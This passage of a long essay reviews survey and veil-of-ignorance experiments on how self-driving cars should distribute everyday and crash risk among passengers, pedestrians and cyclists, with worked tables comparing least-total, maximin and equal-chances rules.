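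The pictures varied in how many people were in the cars on either side, whether the road user on the right was a car occupant or a cyclist, and whether participants were asked to imagine riding in the yellow car. Krügel and Uhl told participants that the chance of a collision was very small but not zero, that it rose as the yellow car got closer to another vehicle, and that the yellow car could not hit both. Any collision would kill everyone involved. Red bars under the two vehicles showed the chance of hitting each. The middle position had the lowest total chance of a collision, and the danger rose more and more steeply towards either side.

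An example with invented numbers illustrates what was at stake. The participant is in the yellow car, between a car carrying five people and a car carrying one.

| Per billion passes | Middle | Slightly towards the lone occupant | Further towards the lone occupant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the car carrying five | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Collisions with the car carrying one | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| All collisions (each kills the participant) | 40 | 41 | 50 |
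| All deaths | 160 | 146 | 140 |

A participant who cared only about her own safety would choose the middle, as would one who wanted as few collisions as possible. Someone following maximin would also choose it, because the person in the yellow car is in every collision and so is always at greatest risk. The least-total rule favours the furthest over of these three positions.

With one person in each car, participants put the yellow car almost exactly in the middle. When one car held more people than the other, they on average moved the yellow car away from the fuller one, accepting a higher total chance of a collision to make the worse collision less likely. Krügel and Uhl checked this by comparing pairs of mirror-image pictures, with the fuller car on the left in one and on the right in the other. The average positions differed significantly in every pair.

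The shift was modest. According to the figures in Krügel and Uhl's 2022 preprint of *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, when one car held five times as many people as the other, participants left it about nine steps more room than when the numbers were equal, which is just under a fifth of the way from the middle to the edge. They were also more reluctant to move left than right. Krügel and Uhl suggest this may come from a German rule that requires drivers to keep a corridor for emergency vehicles between the far-left lane and the others. If so, driving habits affected answers that were supposed to express moral preferences.

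Krügel and Uhl excluded more than half of their 4,104 participants, keeping only the 1,807 who answered both comprehension questions correctly. Among those who remained and positioned an empty car, people who solved an arithmetic puzzle that tempts people into a quick wrong answer left about three steps more room beside the fuller vehicle than people who didn't. The excluded participants might therefore have paid less attention to how many people each vehicle carried. Screening out people who misunderstand the task is reasonable, but a rule meant for everyone shouldn't rest entirely on the preferences of those who pass a comprehension check.

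### Passengers who didn't put themselves first

Participants who imagined riding in the yellow car positioned it much as outside observers did, moving it away from the fuller car even though this raised their own chance of dying. Because a passenger in the yellow car adds one death to any collision, Krügel and Uhl also compared passengers who faced two people on one side and one on the other with observers who faced three and two. Again they found no significant difference.

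Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. In a follow-up, Krügel and Uhl asked 51 people from the original sample to put the car where their own risk as a passenger would be lowest, and their average placement was exactly in the middle. Of another 57 who compared two pictures, 50 picked the safer one.

This contrasts with the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues found in crashes, where people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers but didn't want to buy one. It also weakens one argument for a veil of ignorance. In the crash experiments of Mayer and colleagues, passengers and pedestrians wanted different things, and a veil could narrow that gap. If passengers already choose like outsiders when the risks are small, there is less bias for a veil to remove. A researcher might do just as well by asking people directly where the car should drive.

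That conclusion would be too quick, mainly because the survey asked participants to imagine being in the yellow car or outside the scene, never in the car that the yellow one moved towards. In the invented example, the slight shift raises the passenger's risk by 2.5%, from 40 to 41, but it raises the lone occupant's risk by 25%. The survey therefore tested for self-interest by putting people in a car where generosity would add little to their own risk. Someone who knew she was the lone occupant, or the cyclist, might want the yellow car to stay in the middle, or even to move the other way. A veil could still help settle that disagreement.

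In simulated driving, as in the survey, passengers can protect others by accepting slightly more risk themselves. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares simulated cars that account for only their own risk with cars that account for everyone's. A small increase in the car's own risk cost reduced the risk cost to each of the other road users by 8% to 22%. Passengers who accept small sacrifices would therefore meaningfully reduce the risk to others, if their survey answers predict what they would accept on the road.

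There are several reasons to doubt that they do. The participants risked nothing, and the median participant finished the survey in about four and a half minutes. Krügel and Uhl want to see the finding replicated with real stakes, for example by taking money from participants whenever "their" car has a collision. Imagined stakes can't be the whole explanation, because Mayer and colleagues used them too and found clear differences between roles. But it is easier to imagine being about to die than having a very small chance of dying. Some participants may also have ignored the instruction to picture themselves in the car, in which case they were observers too.

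The finding of no difference is also imprecise. Given the preprint's margins of error, passengers' response to the number of people could have been anywhere from a little over a third to nearly twice as strong as observers'. The data are consistent with a good deal of partial self-protection, but are very hard to reconcile with passengers protecting only themselves.

The crash results also vary more than the contrast suggests. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) found people surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves even in crash dilemmas. In four experiments for *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people to program their own car to save either the driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the choice depended on the perceived risk of injury.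 Differences in the size of the sacrifice, the wording and the sample may therefore explain some of the gap between the German survey and the earlier crash studies.

A better test would use one road layout throughout and randomly assign people to be the passenger, the lone occupant, the cyclist, an observer or someone behind a veil. The researcher could then vary the danger from certain death down to a few chances in a billion. The researcher could also describe the same policy's risk both for a single pass and over a lifetime of travel, because people who happily accept one more chance in a billion may feel differently when they see the total.

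### A cyclist no more fragile than a driver

When the yellow car travelled between a cyclist and a car with one occupant, participants gave the cyclist only slightly more room than they gave a lone car occupant in the same place. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.088). If people had no preference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time. The extra room for the cyclist was clearer when the car on the other side held four or five people. Participants still moved the yellow car towards the cyclist to protect the larger group, but not as far as they moved it towards a lone car occupant.

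Every collision in the survey was fatal to everyone involved, so the cyclist was no more fragile than a person in a car. The small bonus for the cyclist therefore doesn't show that people think cyclists deserve barely any extra room. It must have had a source other than fragility, and Krügel and Uhl suggest that the lower risk cyclists impose on others could justify it.

Making everyone equally fragile helps isolate that motive, but it can change which policy does better. In the earlier overtaking example, the close and wide passes had nearly the same totals, at 240 and 250 points. If a collision harmed car occupants as much as the cyclist, the close pass would total 300 and the wide pass 550. Someone following the least-total rule would then have a strong reason to choose the close pass, only because the researcher had left out the protection the car body gives.

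The yellow car was also empty in every picture with a cyclist, so the German survey provides no evidence on whether passengers would accept more danger to themselves to give a cyclist more room, which is the choice many driving policies involve.

### Eight countries

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to almost 11,000 participants in eight countries with different cultural backgrounds. In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of an accident against its severity instead of simply minimising the probability. The balance they chose hardly differed between countries. The social dilemma found in crash scenarios disappeared in all eight, which makes it less likely that the German result was due to chance or specific to Germany.

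Krügel and Uhl conclude that the world could agree more easily on how self-driving cars should manage everyday risk than on how they should crash. The obvious comparison is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected almost 40 million judgements about crashes. As Krügel describes it, countries fell into three clusters that differed mainly in how strongly they held some preferences, such as sparing the young over the old. But the Moral Machine varied nine factors, including the victims' age and sex, and the preference for saving more people was among the three strongest worldwide. Some of the agreement on everyday risk may therefore come from asking about things people already agree on.

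In all eight countries, cyclists received no bonus beyond what their greater vulnerability would explain. This suggests that people don't favour cyclists merely for being cyclists, but it leaves open the question a driving policy has to settle, which is how much extra room cyclists should get because they are more vulnerable.

### Building a better situation

The evidence favours using ordinary driving as the main task and crash dilemmas to check whether people apply the same principle when the deaths are certain. The situation should give each position a realistic chance of collision and a realistic level of harm, and include the options a real car has. The German survey let participants change only the car's sideways position, but a car behind a cyclist can also slow down or wait. However, experts who contributed to *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically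 Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) pointed out that staying behind another vehicle may be safe at first but become less safe if the car hesitates too long.

The car must also be able to act on whatever distinction people draw. It can usually detect that someone is on a bicycle, but it can't reliably count the people in the next car. Krügel and Uhl imagined a future in which vehicles exchange that information. Until then, a preference for protecting fuller cars is hard to put into practice.

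Some everyday situations are poor choices because the law has already settled them. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, reports on Belgian tests of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, software that needs constant human supervision. On cycle streets, where drivers may not overtake cyclists, the software repeatedly tried to overtake them, and the supervising driver had to step in several times. Asking people how much room the car should leave during such a pass would be pointless because the law forbids the pass. A better situation to put to people is a wide road where overtaking is legal, with a cyclist ahead and a car approaching, because there is still a choice about who bears the risk.

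## Setting the odds of being each road user

A participant who doesn't know which road user she will be still needs some idea of her chances. Giving cyclists more room is worthwhile for someone who will probably be on a bicycle, but not for someone who will almost certainly be in a car. The researcher has to tell participants their odds or let them guess, and there are two obvious ways to calculate them.

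*Per-person odds* give the participant an equal chance of being each individual, so they are more likely to be in a larger group. *Per-role odds* give them an equal chance of being each kind of road user, regardless of how many people have that role. If a car with one passenger approaches four pedestrians, per-person odds give the participant a 20% chance of being the passenger and an 80% chance of being a pedestrian, while per-role odds make it 50% each. The two methods give the same odds when each role has one person, as in the overtaking example with one cyclist, one passenger and one oncoming driver.

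Decision theorists speak of *risk* when the chooser knows the odds and of *ambiguity* when she doesn't. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) calls Harsanyi's veil "thin", because people behind it know they have an equal chance of being anyone, and Rawls's "thick". If an experimenter tells participants only that they "could be" any of the people in the scene, the veil is closer to the thick one, but two participants with the same values may then choose different policies because they guessed different odds.

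### A one-in-ten chance of being the passenger

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports a series of experiments, with 6,261 participants in total, that used stated odds of being each person affected by a dilemma. Participants behind the veil first imagine that they could be any of these people and choose what they would want for themselves. They then give a moral judgement on the ordinary version of the dilemma, without the odds. The basic control group sees only the ordinary version. The researchers treat the choice behind the veil as the intervention and measure its effect by comparing the two groups' moral judgements.

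In the self-driving-car version, a car with one passenger is heading for nine pedestrians. It can swerve into a wall, which kills the passenger, or stay on course and kill the pedestrians. Participants had a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian. According to the instructions, quoted by Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) in *Moral Decision Making*, a law that made the car swerve would give participants a 9 in 10 chance of living, and a law that made it stay on course would give them a 1 in 10 chance. Participants were to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective".

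After this exercise, participants were more likely than the control group to favour saving the greater number in the ordinary dilemma. The same thing happened in an experiment with real money, where participants decided whether a $200 donation would cure one American of blindness or go to a charity in India. Those behind the veil had a one-in-three chance of being the American who could benefit and a two-in-three chance of being an Indian who could. Huang told Marketplace (2020) that they were more likely than other participants to choose the Indian charity afterwards.

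The exercise involves arithmetic, probabilities and imagining other people's situations, any of which might change someone's judgement without making her more impartial. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, describe how the 2019 study controlled for this. In a preregistered experiment with 735 participants, the control group did the same exercise with the odds reversed, giving them a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 1 in 10 chance of being one of the nine pedestrians. When both groups then faced the ordinary dilemma, those who had been given equal odds of being each person were more willing to accept a car that minimises deaths.

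Both groups had done the same sort of calculation, so calculation alone can't explain the difference between them. Huang and colleagues go further and say that only impartial thinking separated the two groups. That seems too strong, because reversing the odds also reverses the selfish answer. A control participant had a 90% chance of surviving if the car stayed on course. If she chose that option and then stuck to it, the groups would differ even if nobody had become more impartial. Huang and colleagues report that anchoring (here, staying close to an earlier answer) does not explain their results. That counts against this explanation, but the experiment with reversed odds can't rule it out.

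### Even odds of being a passenger or a pedestrian

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, object to the odds. A participant with a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian will want the car to swerve whether she cares only about herself or wants to save as many people as possible. Researchers can't tell from her choice which motive she had, and the instruction to be selfish makes the selfish reading more natural.

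They describe swerving as risk-averse and staying on course as risk-seeking, which isn't quite right. Someone is risk-averse if she prefers a safer prospect even when a gamble offers as much or more on average. Here both options are gambles between living and dying, and swerving offers better odds of living, so even a risk-seeking person would choose it. Their objection doesn't depend on these labels.

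Their alternative is an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian. If *q* is the chance of being the passenger, the participant survives with probability 1 − *q* when the car swerves and *q* when it stays on course. These probabilities are equal only when *q* is one half, regardless of the number of pedestrians. The table shows the formula applied to one passenger and nine pedestrians.

| Chance of being the passenger | Survival if the car swerves | Survival if it stays on course | Chance of being the passenger, relative to being any one pedestrian |
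|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (per-person odds) | 90% | 10% | equal |
| 1 in 2 (per-role odds) | 50% | 50% | 9 times as high |
| 9 in 10 (reversed control) | 10% | 90% | 81 times as high |

With per-role odds, a selfish participant has no reason to prefer either option. If most people still want the car to swerve, they presumably care about the number of deaths.

Martin and colleagues ran three experiments with 300 people each, using a story about one car passenger and ten pedestrians. Some participants read the story only from the passenger's perspective, as in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues. Others read that they could be the passenger or one of the pedestrians. In the first two experiments, the story was about the participant for half the sample and about a stranger for the other half. Everyone rated the morality of a car that swerves and a car that stays on course on separate 10-point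 scales, and divided a £50,000 budget between the two. The second experiment repeated the first but left out the stranger's name, Sam, in case it had affected the answers.

| Preference for the swerving car over the other | Passenger's side only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Moral rating, first experiment | 1.21 | 5.00 |
| Moral rating, second experiment | 1.14 | 4.53 |
| Spending, story about the participant, first experiment | −£10,040 | £30,027 |
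| Spending, story about the participant, second experiment | −£5,973 | £28,360 |
| Spending, story about a stranger, first experiment | £10,640 | £32,813 |
| Spending, story about a stranger, second experiment | £11,307 | £30,813 |

In the first experiment, people who imagined themselves as the passenger put about £20,000 of their budget into the swerving car. People who might have been on either side put in about twice as much, £40,000. Since everyone had to spend the whole budget, we can't tell from the amounts whether anyone wanted a self-driving car.

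The third experiment therefore measured how willing participants were to buy and ride in each car, and replaced the stranger with a family member beside the participant. Participants who saw only the passenger's perspective rated their willingness to buy the swerving car 1.09 points lower than the other car, and their willingness to ride in it 1.27 points lower. Those who saw both perspectives rated the swerving car 2.86 points higher for buying and 2.90 points higher for riding. The riding result is more telling because anyone who rides in the car is its passenger and cannot be one of the pedestrians it saves. Martin (2020) found the same preference in her thesis, *The Construction of Utilitarian Moral Behaviour*, when participants chose between the cars instead of rating them.

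But nobody told the participants that their odds were even. They read that they could be "the sole passenger" or "one of the 10 pedestrians". A participant who counts eleven people in the scene may reasonably conclude that she has a 10 in 11 chance of being a pedestrian, so swerving is again in her own interest. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what people choose when the odds are ambiguous, but they don't separate concern for others from self-interest, as explicitly even odds would have.

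The stories about a stranger are more useful for that purpose, since self-interest should affect people's answers less when somebody else is in danger. Adding the pedestrians' side to these stories raised the extra spending on the swerving car by about £22,000 in the first experiment and £19,500 in the second, more than half the rise among people who imagined themselves in the scene. Much of the effect may come from making people think about the pedestrians, whatever odds they had in mind.

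### Equal between persons or equal between roles?

Bruno and colleagues side with Martin and her co-authors, describing the odds in the 2019 study as uneven and the later version as more faithful to the veil of ignorance. The odds are uneven between the two roles, but the chooser is equally likely to be any of the ten people, which is the equality Harsanyi asked for. He wanted the chooser's self-interest to substitute for impartial concern, and it can do so only if she has the same chance of being each person. Self-interest favours swerving because swerving saves more people, so this is not a flaw in the design.

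Per-role odds are harder to defend as a form of impartiality. With one passenger and nine pedestrians, the chooser is nine times as likely to be the passenger as to be any given pedestrian, so the passenger's life counts nine times as much in her calculation. Adding more pedestrians makes each of them count for less. These odds also don't come from Rawls, who gave the people behind his veil no odds.

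A defender of per-role odds could answer that they are a way to measure people's motives, not a theory of justice. They cancel out self-interest in a crash dilemma, so researchers can test whether people care about how many people are harmed. That is a good use for them, but participants' choice of a policy under those odds wouldn't show that the policy is fair.

The equal odds in the 2019 study also limit what it can show. Greene, Huang and Bazerman (2022), in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. But the researchers chose odds that count each person equally and told participants to look after themselves. Anyone who wants to live will then favour the greater number, because that gives them a 90% chance of survival instead of 10%. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*,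 argues that whether to assign probabilities behind the veil is a question of political philosophy, not a technical one. If so, the experiment can't answer it, since the researchers had to answer it before they could write the instructions. They did find that many people carry their preference for the greater number over into moral judgements made without the odds. That gives consequentialism some support, but only among people who already accept equal odds as the right test of fairness.

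### How the odds decide between four policies

The dispute over per-person and per-role odds matters more for driving policy than for crashes. In the town with 10 pedestrians, 20 cyclists and 70 car occupants per 100 road users, per-person odds set the chooser's chance of being in each role to that role's share of road users. Her expected risk is then the population average, which is 6.6 under policy A. Per-role odds give her a one-third chance of each role, which raises her expected risk under A to (12 + 20 + 2) / 3 = 11.33. The table gives both figures for all four policies. Its last three rows split car occupants into more than one role, assuming everyone in a car faces the same risk.

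| Expected serious injuries a year per 100,000 people | A | B | C | D | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-person odds | 6.6 | 7.8 | 6.95 | 7.29 | A |
| Per-role odds, car occupants as one role | 11.33 | 8.67 | 9.5 | 8.97 | B |
| Per-role odds, car occupants as two roles | 9 | 8.25 | 8.25 | 8.1 | D |
| Per-role odds, car occupants as three roles | 7.6 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.58 | C |
| Per-role odds, car occupants as four roles | 6.67 | 7.83 | 7 | 7.23 | A |

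A selfish participant chooses policy A with per-person odds and policy B with per-role odds, even though the roads and her values are the same. A researcher who favored one policy could therefore get participants to choose it by setting the odds, and might do so without noticing.

The lower rows show a more serious problem with per-role odds. Drivers and their passengers are arguably different kinds of road user, as are people in the front and back seats, or people in taxis. Each further division makes the chooser more likely to be in a car, and in this example a designer can make any of the four policies win just by deciding how finely to divide car occupants. Per-person odds don't have this problem, because relabelling people doesn't change how many there are.

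The difficulty remains if the odds are left unstated. Suppose a participant correctly assumes that there are two cyclists for every pedestrian, but has to guess how likely she is to be outside a car. If her guess is below about 35%, policy A gives her the lowest risk by her estimate. Policy C does if it is between 35% and 45%, and policy B if it is higher. The true figure is 30%, so overestimating it by just over about five percentage points would lead her to prefer a different policy.

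Equal odds of being in each role cancel self-interest in a crash dilemma because each option is certain to kill everyone on one side. Here, all four policies spread small risks over everybody, and equal odds give a selfish participant a definite reason to choose B. To make her indifferent between A and B, the researcher would need to set the odds at about 13% for pedestrians, 26% for cyclists and 61% for car occupants, which would put her risk at about 8 per 100,000 under either policy. Those odds would work if A and B were the only options, but they would make C safer for her than both.

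It is more practical to use odds that favour one policy and look for people who choose another. With per-person odds, someone who chooses B accepts an extra 1.2 injuries per 100,000 in her own expected risk. If she has understood the numbers, she is probably trying to protect cyclists. Someone who chooses A could be selfish or could want the lowest total. With per-role odds, someone who chooses A accepts an extra 2.67 injuries per 100,000, which suggests a real commitment to the lowest total, while someone who chooses B could simply be selfish. A researcher could randomly assign each participant to one kind of odds. If most chose A with per-person odds and B with per-role odds, they would probably be minimising their own risk. A majority for B in both groups would be much better evidence that people want to protect whoever is at greatest risk.

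Neither research team made that comparison. The experiment with reversed odds comes closest, and in it the odds behind the veil affected later moral judgements. That is a reason to expect the odds to matter in traffic too.

### Odds for people who walk, cycle and drive

So far each resident of the town has travelled in only one way. But a real person may cycle to work on Monday, drive to the shops on Saturday and walk from the car park. In their 2017 commentary on Bonnefon and colleagues, Martin and co-authors point out that anyone who buys a car will also be a pedestrian. A car that protects its passengers whatever the harm to others benefits her while she is inside it, but other people's cars of the same kind put her at risk when she gets out.

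The veil has less to hide when each person travels in several ways. Suppose everyone in the town spent 10% of their travel on foot, 20% on a bicycle and 70% in a car, and that the injury rates applied in proportion. Each person's yearly risk would be 6.6 under policy A and 7.8 under B. Everyone would be safer under A, so the most self-interested people and those most concerned for the worst-off would agree on it. The danger while cycling would still be high, but no group would bear it for the benefit of another.

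Suppose instead that half the residents spend 20% of their travel on foot, 40% on a bicycle and 40% in a car, and the other half always go by car. The town's totals are the same as before. Moving from A to B lowers the yearly risk of the mixed travellers by 2.6, from 11.2 to 8.6, and raises that of the others by 5, from 2 to 7. The move still helps the people at greater risk, but when each person had only one way of travelling, it lowered each cyclist's risk by 10. An experiment that treats cyclists as a separate population will therefore exaggerate how differently the choice of rule affects different people, unless many cyclists hardly ever travel any other way.

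The best odds for traffic are probably an equal chance of being each resident, with that resident's whole pattern of travel. A participant might learn that she has a 50% chance of being a mixed traveller and a 50% chance of always going by car, and see each group's yearly risk. This keeps Harsanyi's equality between persons and also shows participants that people who can't drive, or who depend on a bicycle, face the danger every day.

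A resident's risk depends on how much she travels, which can be measured in any unit as long as the injury rates use the same one. Someone who walks for two hours a week, at 3 serious injuries per million hours, has a weekly risk of 6 in a million. At 5 km/h she covers 10 kilometres, and the equivalent rate is 0.6 injuries per million kilometres, which gives the same risk. If the researcher takes the odds from trips but the injury rates from distance, the result will overstate the risk from walking, because most walks are short and so make up a larger share of trips than of distance.

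Shares of road deaths would be a worse source for the odds because they already reflect how dangerous each way of travelling is. Under policy A, cyclists are 20% of the people in the town but suffer 61% of the serious injuries. Giving participants a 61% chance of being a cyclist and then showing them the cyclists' high injury rate would count the danger twice.

The odds should also fit the situation. A policy for passing cyclists on country roads affects far fewer pedestrians than a policy for shopping streets. A researcher asking about one kind of road should count only the travel people do there near cars that follow the policy, which excludes a cyclist's hours on a park path.

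Even accurate counts have a drawback, because the number of cyclists depends partly on how safe cycling is. Suppose policy A frightens half the town's cyclists into cars, leaving 10 pedestrians, 10 cyclists and 80 car occupants per 100 people. With the new per-person odds, the expected risk is 4.8 under A and 7.5 under B. A's advantage has grown from 1.2 to 2.7, partly because it drove people off their bicycles. Per-role odds would avoid this, since cyclists keep their one-third share however few remain, but they would also keep an equal share for a way of travelling that people had given up because they disliked it. A better remedy is to estimate how many people would cycle under each policy and give participants separate odds for each policy. Those estimates will be uncertain, so the researcher should check whether a plausible error in them would change which policy has the lowest expected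 risk.

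## Offering a rule for the worst-off and a rule of equal chances

In the veil experiments by Huang's and Martin's teams, the car could only swerve or stay on course. Participants could not choose a rule that protects whoever is worst off, or one that gives everyone the same chance. Other researchers have since offered such rules, and many participants chose them.

### A crash with three possible outcomes

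Bruno and colleagues used a scene with one passenger in a self-driving car and three pedestrians. The traffic lights have failed, and two of the pedestrians are in the middle of the road with the third just behind them. The car has no time to brake but can make one of three manoeuvres. Participants saw only each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre. The manoeuvres were labelled "Behaviour 1", "Behaviour 2" and "Behaviour 3" so that nobody could choose one because its name sounded fair. The last two columns of the table follow from the other four.

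| Chance of survival | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger protection | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Least total | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 74.5% | 1.02 |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 52% | 1.92 |

Bruno and colleagues describe the maximin option's expected value as just below that of the least-total option, but it is 22.5 points lower and only 2 points above that of passenger protection. Raising the lowest chance of survival from 1% to 38% means 0.9 more expected deaths per crash, so the choice is a demanding test of how much people care about the worst-off person.

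It is a less precise test of why they care. The maximin option also has the smallest average gap between two people's chances, at 27 points, compared with 49 for least total and 65 for passenger protection. It is also the only option that meets a risk cap of, say, a 70% chance of death. Someone who chose it could therefore have been following the maximin rule, a rule of equal chances, or a risk cap.

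In the first study, 239 Italians recruited online answered three versions in a fixed order. In the first version, the columns were labeled "unknown character", so participants couldn't tell whose chances were whose. The second showed the roles but not which person the participant would be, and the third told participants their own role. In the second study, 76 unpaid volunteers recruited mainly through social networks saw several scenes of each kind in random order. The table gives the choices from behind the veil. The second study's percentages are shares of about 152 choices, two from each participant.

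| Share of choices | Passenger protection | Least total | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, roles hidden | 3.8% | 63.6% | 32.6% |
| First study, roles shown | 6.2% | 51.9% | 41.8% |
| Second study, roles hidden | 3.3% | 46.1% | 50.7% |
| Second study, roles shown | 4.6% | 38.4% | 57.0% |

With only two options, all of these people would have had to vote for killing the passenger or killing two pedestrians, but between a third and more than half of the choices were for neither.

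We can't tell why maximin did so much better in the second study. Bruno and colleagues point to the order of the scenes, since some participants had already imagined being the person the car would sacrifice and may have carried that over to the scenes behind the veil. But the second study also had new scenes and a smaller sample, recruited differently. The safest conclusion is that support for maximin is substantial and that its exact level depends on the details of the experiment.

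### Which veil was Rawls's?

The researchers meant hidden roles to represent Rawls's veil and visible roles to represent Harsanyi's, so they expected more support for maximin when the roles were hidden. In the first study, support for maximin instead rose nine points once participants could see the roles. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the labels made people think more about how the risk was spread. But everyone saw the hidden version first, so some may have reconsidered when they saw the same numbers again. In the second study, where the order was random, the difference was in the same direction but smaller and not statistically significant.

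The result is less surprising than it looks, because neither version was much like Rawls's veil. In both, participants were given exact chances of survival and told that they had "even odds" of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians, whereas Rawls's chooser has no such odds.

The hidden version is arguably closer to Harsanyi's. If the roles are visible, "even odds" could mean a one-in-four chance of being each person (per-person odds) or a one-in-two chance of being the passenger (per-role odds). If they are hidden, a participant doesn't know which column is the passenger's, so she has a one-in-four chance of being in each column under either reading. Harsanyi gave his chooser this same equal chance, and the least-total option did best when the roles were hidden.

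### What the odds can and can't explain

Once the roles are visible, the two readings favour different options.

| Chooser's own chance of survival, roles shown | Passenger protection | Least total | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-person odds | 50% | 74.5% | 52% |
| Per-role odds | 66% | 50% | 49% |

Someone who took "even odds" to mean an equal chance of being in each role, and who wanted only to survive, would have chosen passenger protection, but only 6% of participants did. Most participants therefore either thought they were more likely to be a pedestrian or weren't trying to maximise their own chance of survival. If a selfish chooser is equally likely to be each pedestrian, the least-total option is best for her as long as her chance of being the passenger is below 40%. Its supporters may therefore have been selfish people who assumed they were equally likely to be any of the four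 people, or people who wanted to save as many lives as possible.

The votes for maximin are more informative, because that option is never the best one for the chooser, whatever her odds of being each person. Suppose the car tossed a coin between the least-total option and passenger protection. The passenger and the first two pedestrians would each have a 50% chance of survival, and the third pedestrian would have 99%. All four would be better off than under the maximin option, which gives them 42%, 38%, 38% and 90%. The chooser would therefore do better with the coin toss than with maximin. At least one of the two options in the toss must be at least as good for her as the toss, so that option is also better for her than maximin.

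At least 42% of participants in the first study therefore chose an option that wasn't the best for their own survival, however they understood the odds. They may have wanted to protect the worst-off person or objected to any manoeuvre that left somebody almost certain to die. Some may have feared for themselves and guarded against the 1% without considering how likely it was, which is close to how Rawls's chooser reasons. Others may have picked the option that looked like a compromise. The participants had passed two questions on percentages and proportions, but that doesn't mean they averaged the four columns.

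### What people chose once they knew their role

In the first study's last version, half the participants learned that they were the passenger and half that they were a pedestrian directly in the car's path. In the second study, every participant was a pedestrian, and the least-total option would sacrifice them in some scenes and save them in others.

| Known role | Passenger protection or its equivalent | Least total | Maximin |
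|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger, whom least total sacrifices | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| Pedestrian, whom least total saves (first study) | 5% | 72% | 23% |
| Pedestrian, whom least total sacrifices | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Pedestrian, whom least total saves (second study) | 3% | 64% | 33% |

The pedestrians facing sacrifice chose much as the passengers did, so both groups were apparently responding to the prospect of dying rather than to being in the car. This supports using a veil, because if someone votes for the option with the least total harm and that option saves her, we can't tell much from her vote about whether she thinks it fair.

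Maximin was the most popular choice among people whom the least-total option would sacrifice. It let them be partly selfish, raising their own chance of survival from 1% to about 40%, whereas the fully selfish option would have sacrificed two others. But 23% of the first study's pedestrians also chose maximin, although it cut their own chance from 99% to 38%. Their choice was hypothetical, and they had just answered two versions with the same numbers, so some may only have wanted to be consistent.

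At the end of the first study, participants rated cars that followed each rule, this time with the rules described in words. On average, they found the least-total car the most morally acceptable and were most willing to buy it. Those who had chosen maximin every time rated the maximin car as more moral than consistent supporters of least total did, but they weren't correspondingly more willing to buy it.

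### From maximin to a coin toss

The coin toss that beats the maximin option follows the *equal-chances rule*, which gives each side the same chance of survival, by lottery if necessary, however many people are on each side. Bruno and colleagues didn't offer this coin toss. It would have raised the lowest chance of survival from 38% to 50% and the average from 52% to about 62%, so a supporter of maximin should prefer it.

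The same reasoning applies to the classic dilemma of one certain death against five, where maximin alone produces a tie. If a lottery is possible, a fair coin toss breaks the tie by giving everyone a 50% chance of survival. A strict supporter of maximin who judges people's chances before the toss therefore favors the equal-chances rule.

She might still refuse to toss the coin. After the toss, the car makes a manoeuvre that leaves someone with a 1% chance of survival, whereas under the maximin option nobody's chance falls below 38% before the collision. Both options leave survival to luck, but with the coin the car first selects who will be sacrificed. An experimenter could find out how much this matters by adding the toss as a fourth option. If most maximin voters switched to it, they presumably wanted to improve the worst-off person's chance. If they stayed with maximin, they probably disliked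 having a machine pick a victim, even at random.

### How many people want a lottery?

*Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?* (Matros, Bilen and Matros, 2026) reports three experiments on crashes in which a self-driving car can save one life or many. The researchers found robust support for a 50:50 rule that gives passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival. The preference persisted when they described the problem differently, and it remained prominent when they added other rules based on probabilities. Adding those rules matters because a coin toss offered as the only alternative to two certain outcomes could attract anyone who dislikes both.

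Earlier experiments had found that a large minority of people would use a lottery. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) begins with a laboratory task in Germany in which people could lose real money. Participants earned credits, averaging €8.70, by doing tedious work. One person in each group of four then had to cancel the earnings of one group member, cancel those of the other two, or let a computer pick one of these two outcomes with equal probability. Of the 50 people who made this decision, 48% cancelled one person's earnings and 46% let the computer choose. When another 52 people made the same choice hypothetically, 56% cancelled one person's earnings and 35% let the computer choose. The researchers conclude that randomising is more appealing when the consequences are real, but with samples this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

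People might leave a decision to a computer just to avoid responsibility for it. The design deals with one form of this, because the deciders knew they would find out who had lost money even if they randomised. Bodenschatz and colleagues also asked 72 other students to divide 100 points between the three kinds of decider according to how moral their choices were. Half gave the most points to the person who randomised, and 46% gave the most to the person who cancelled one set of earnings. This shows that many people regard randomising as morally good, though not that the original deciders had that motive, since the raters were different people.

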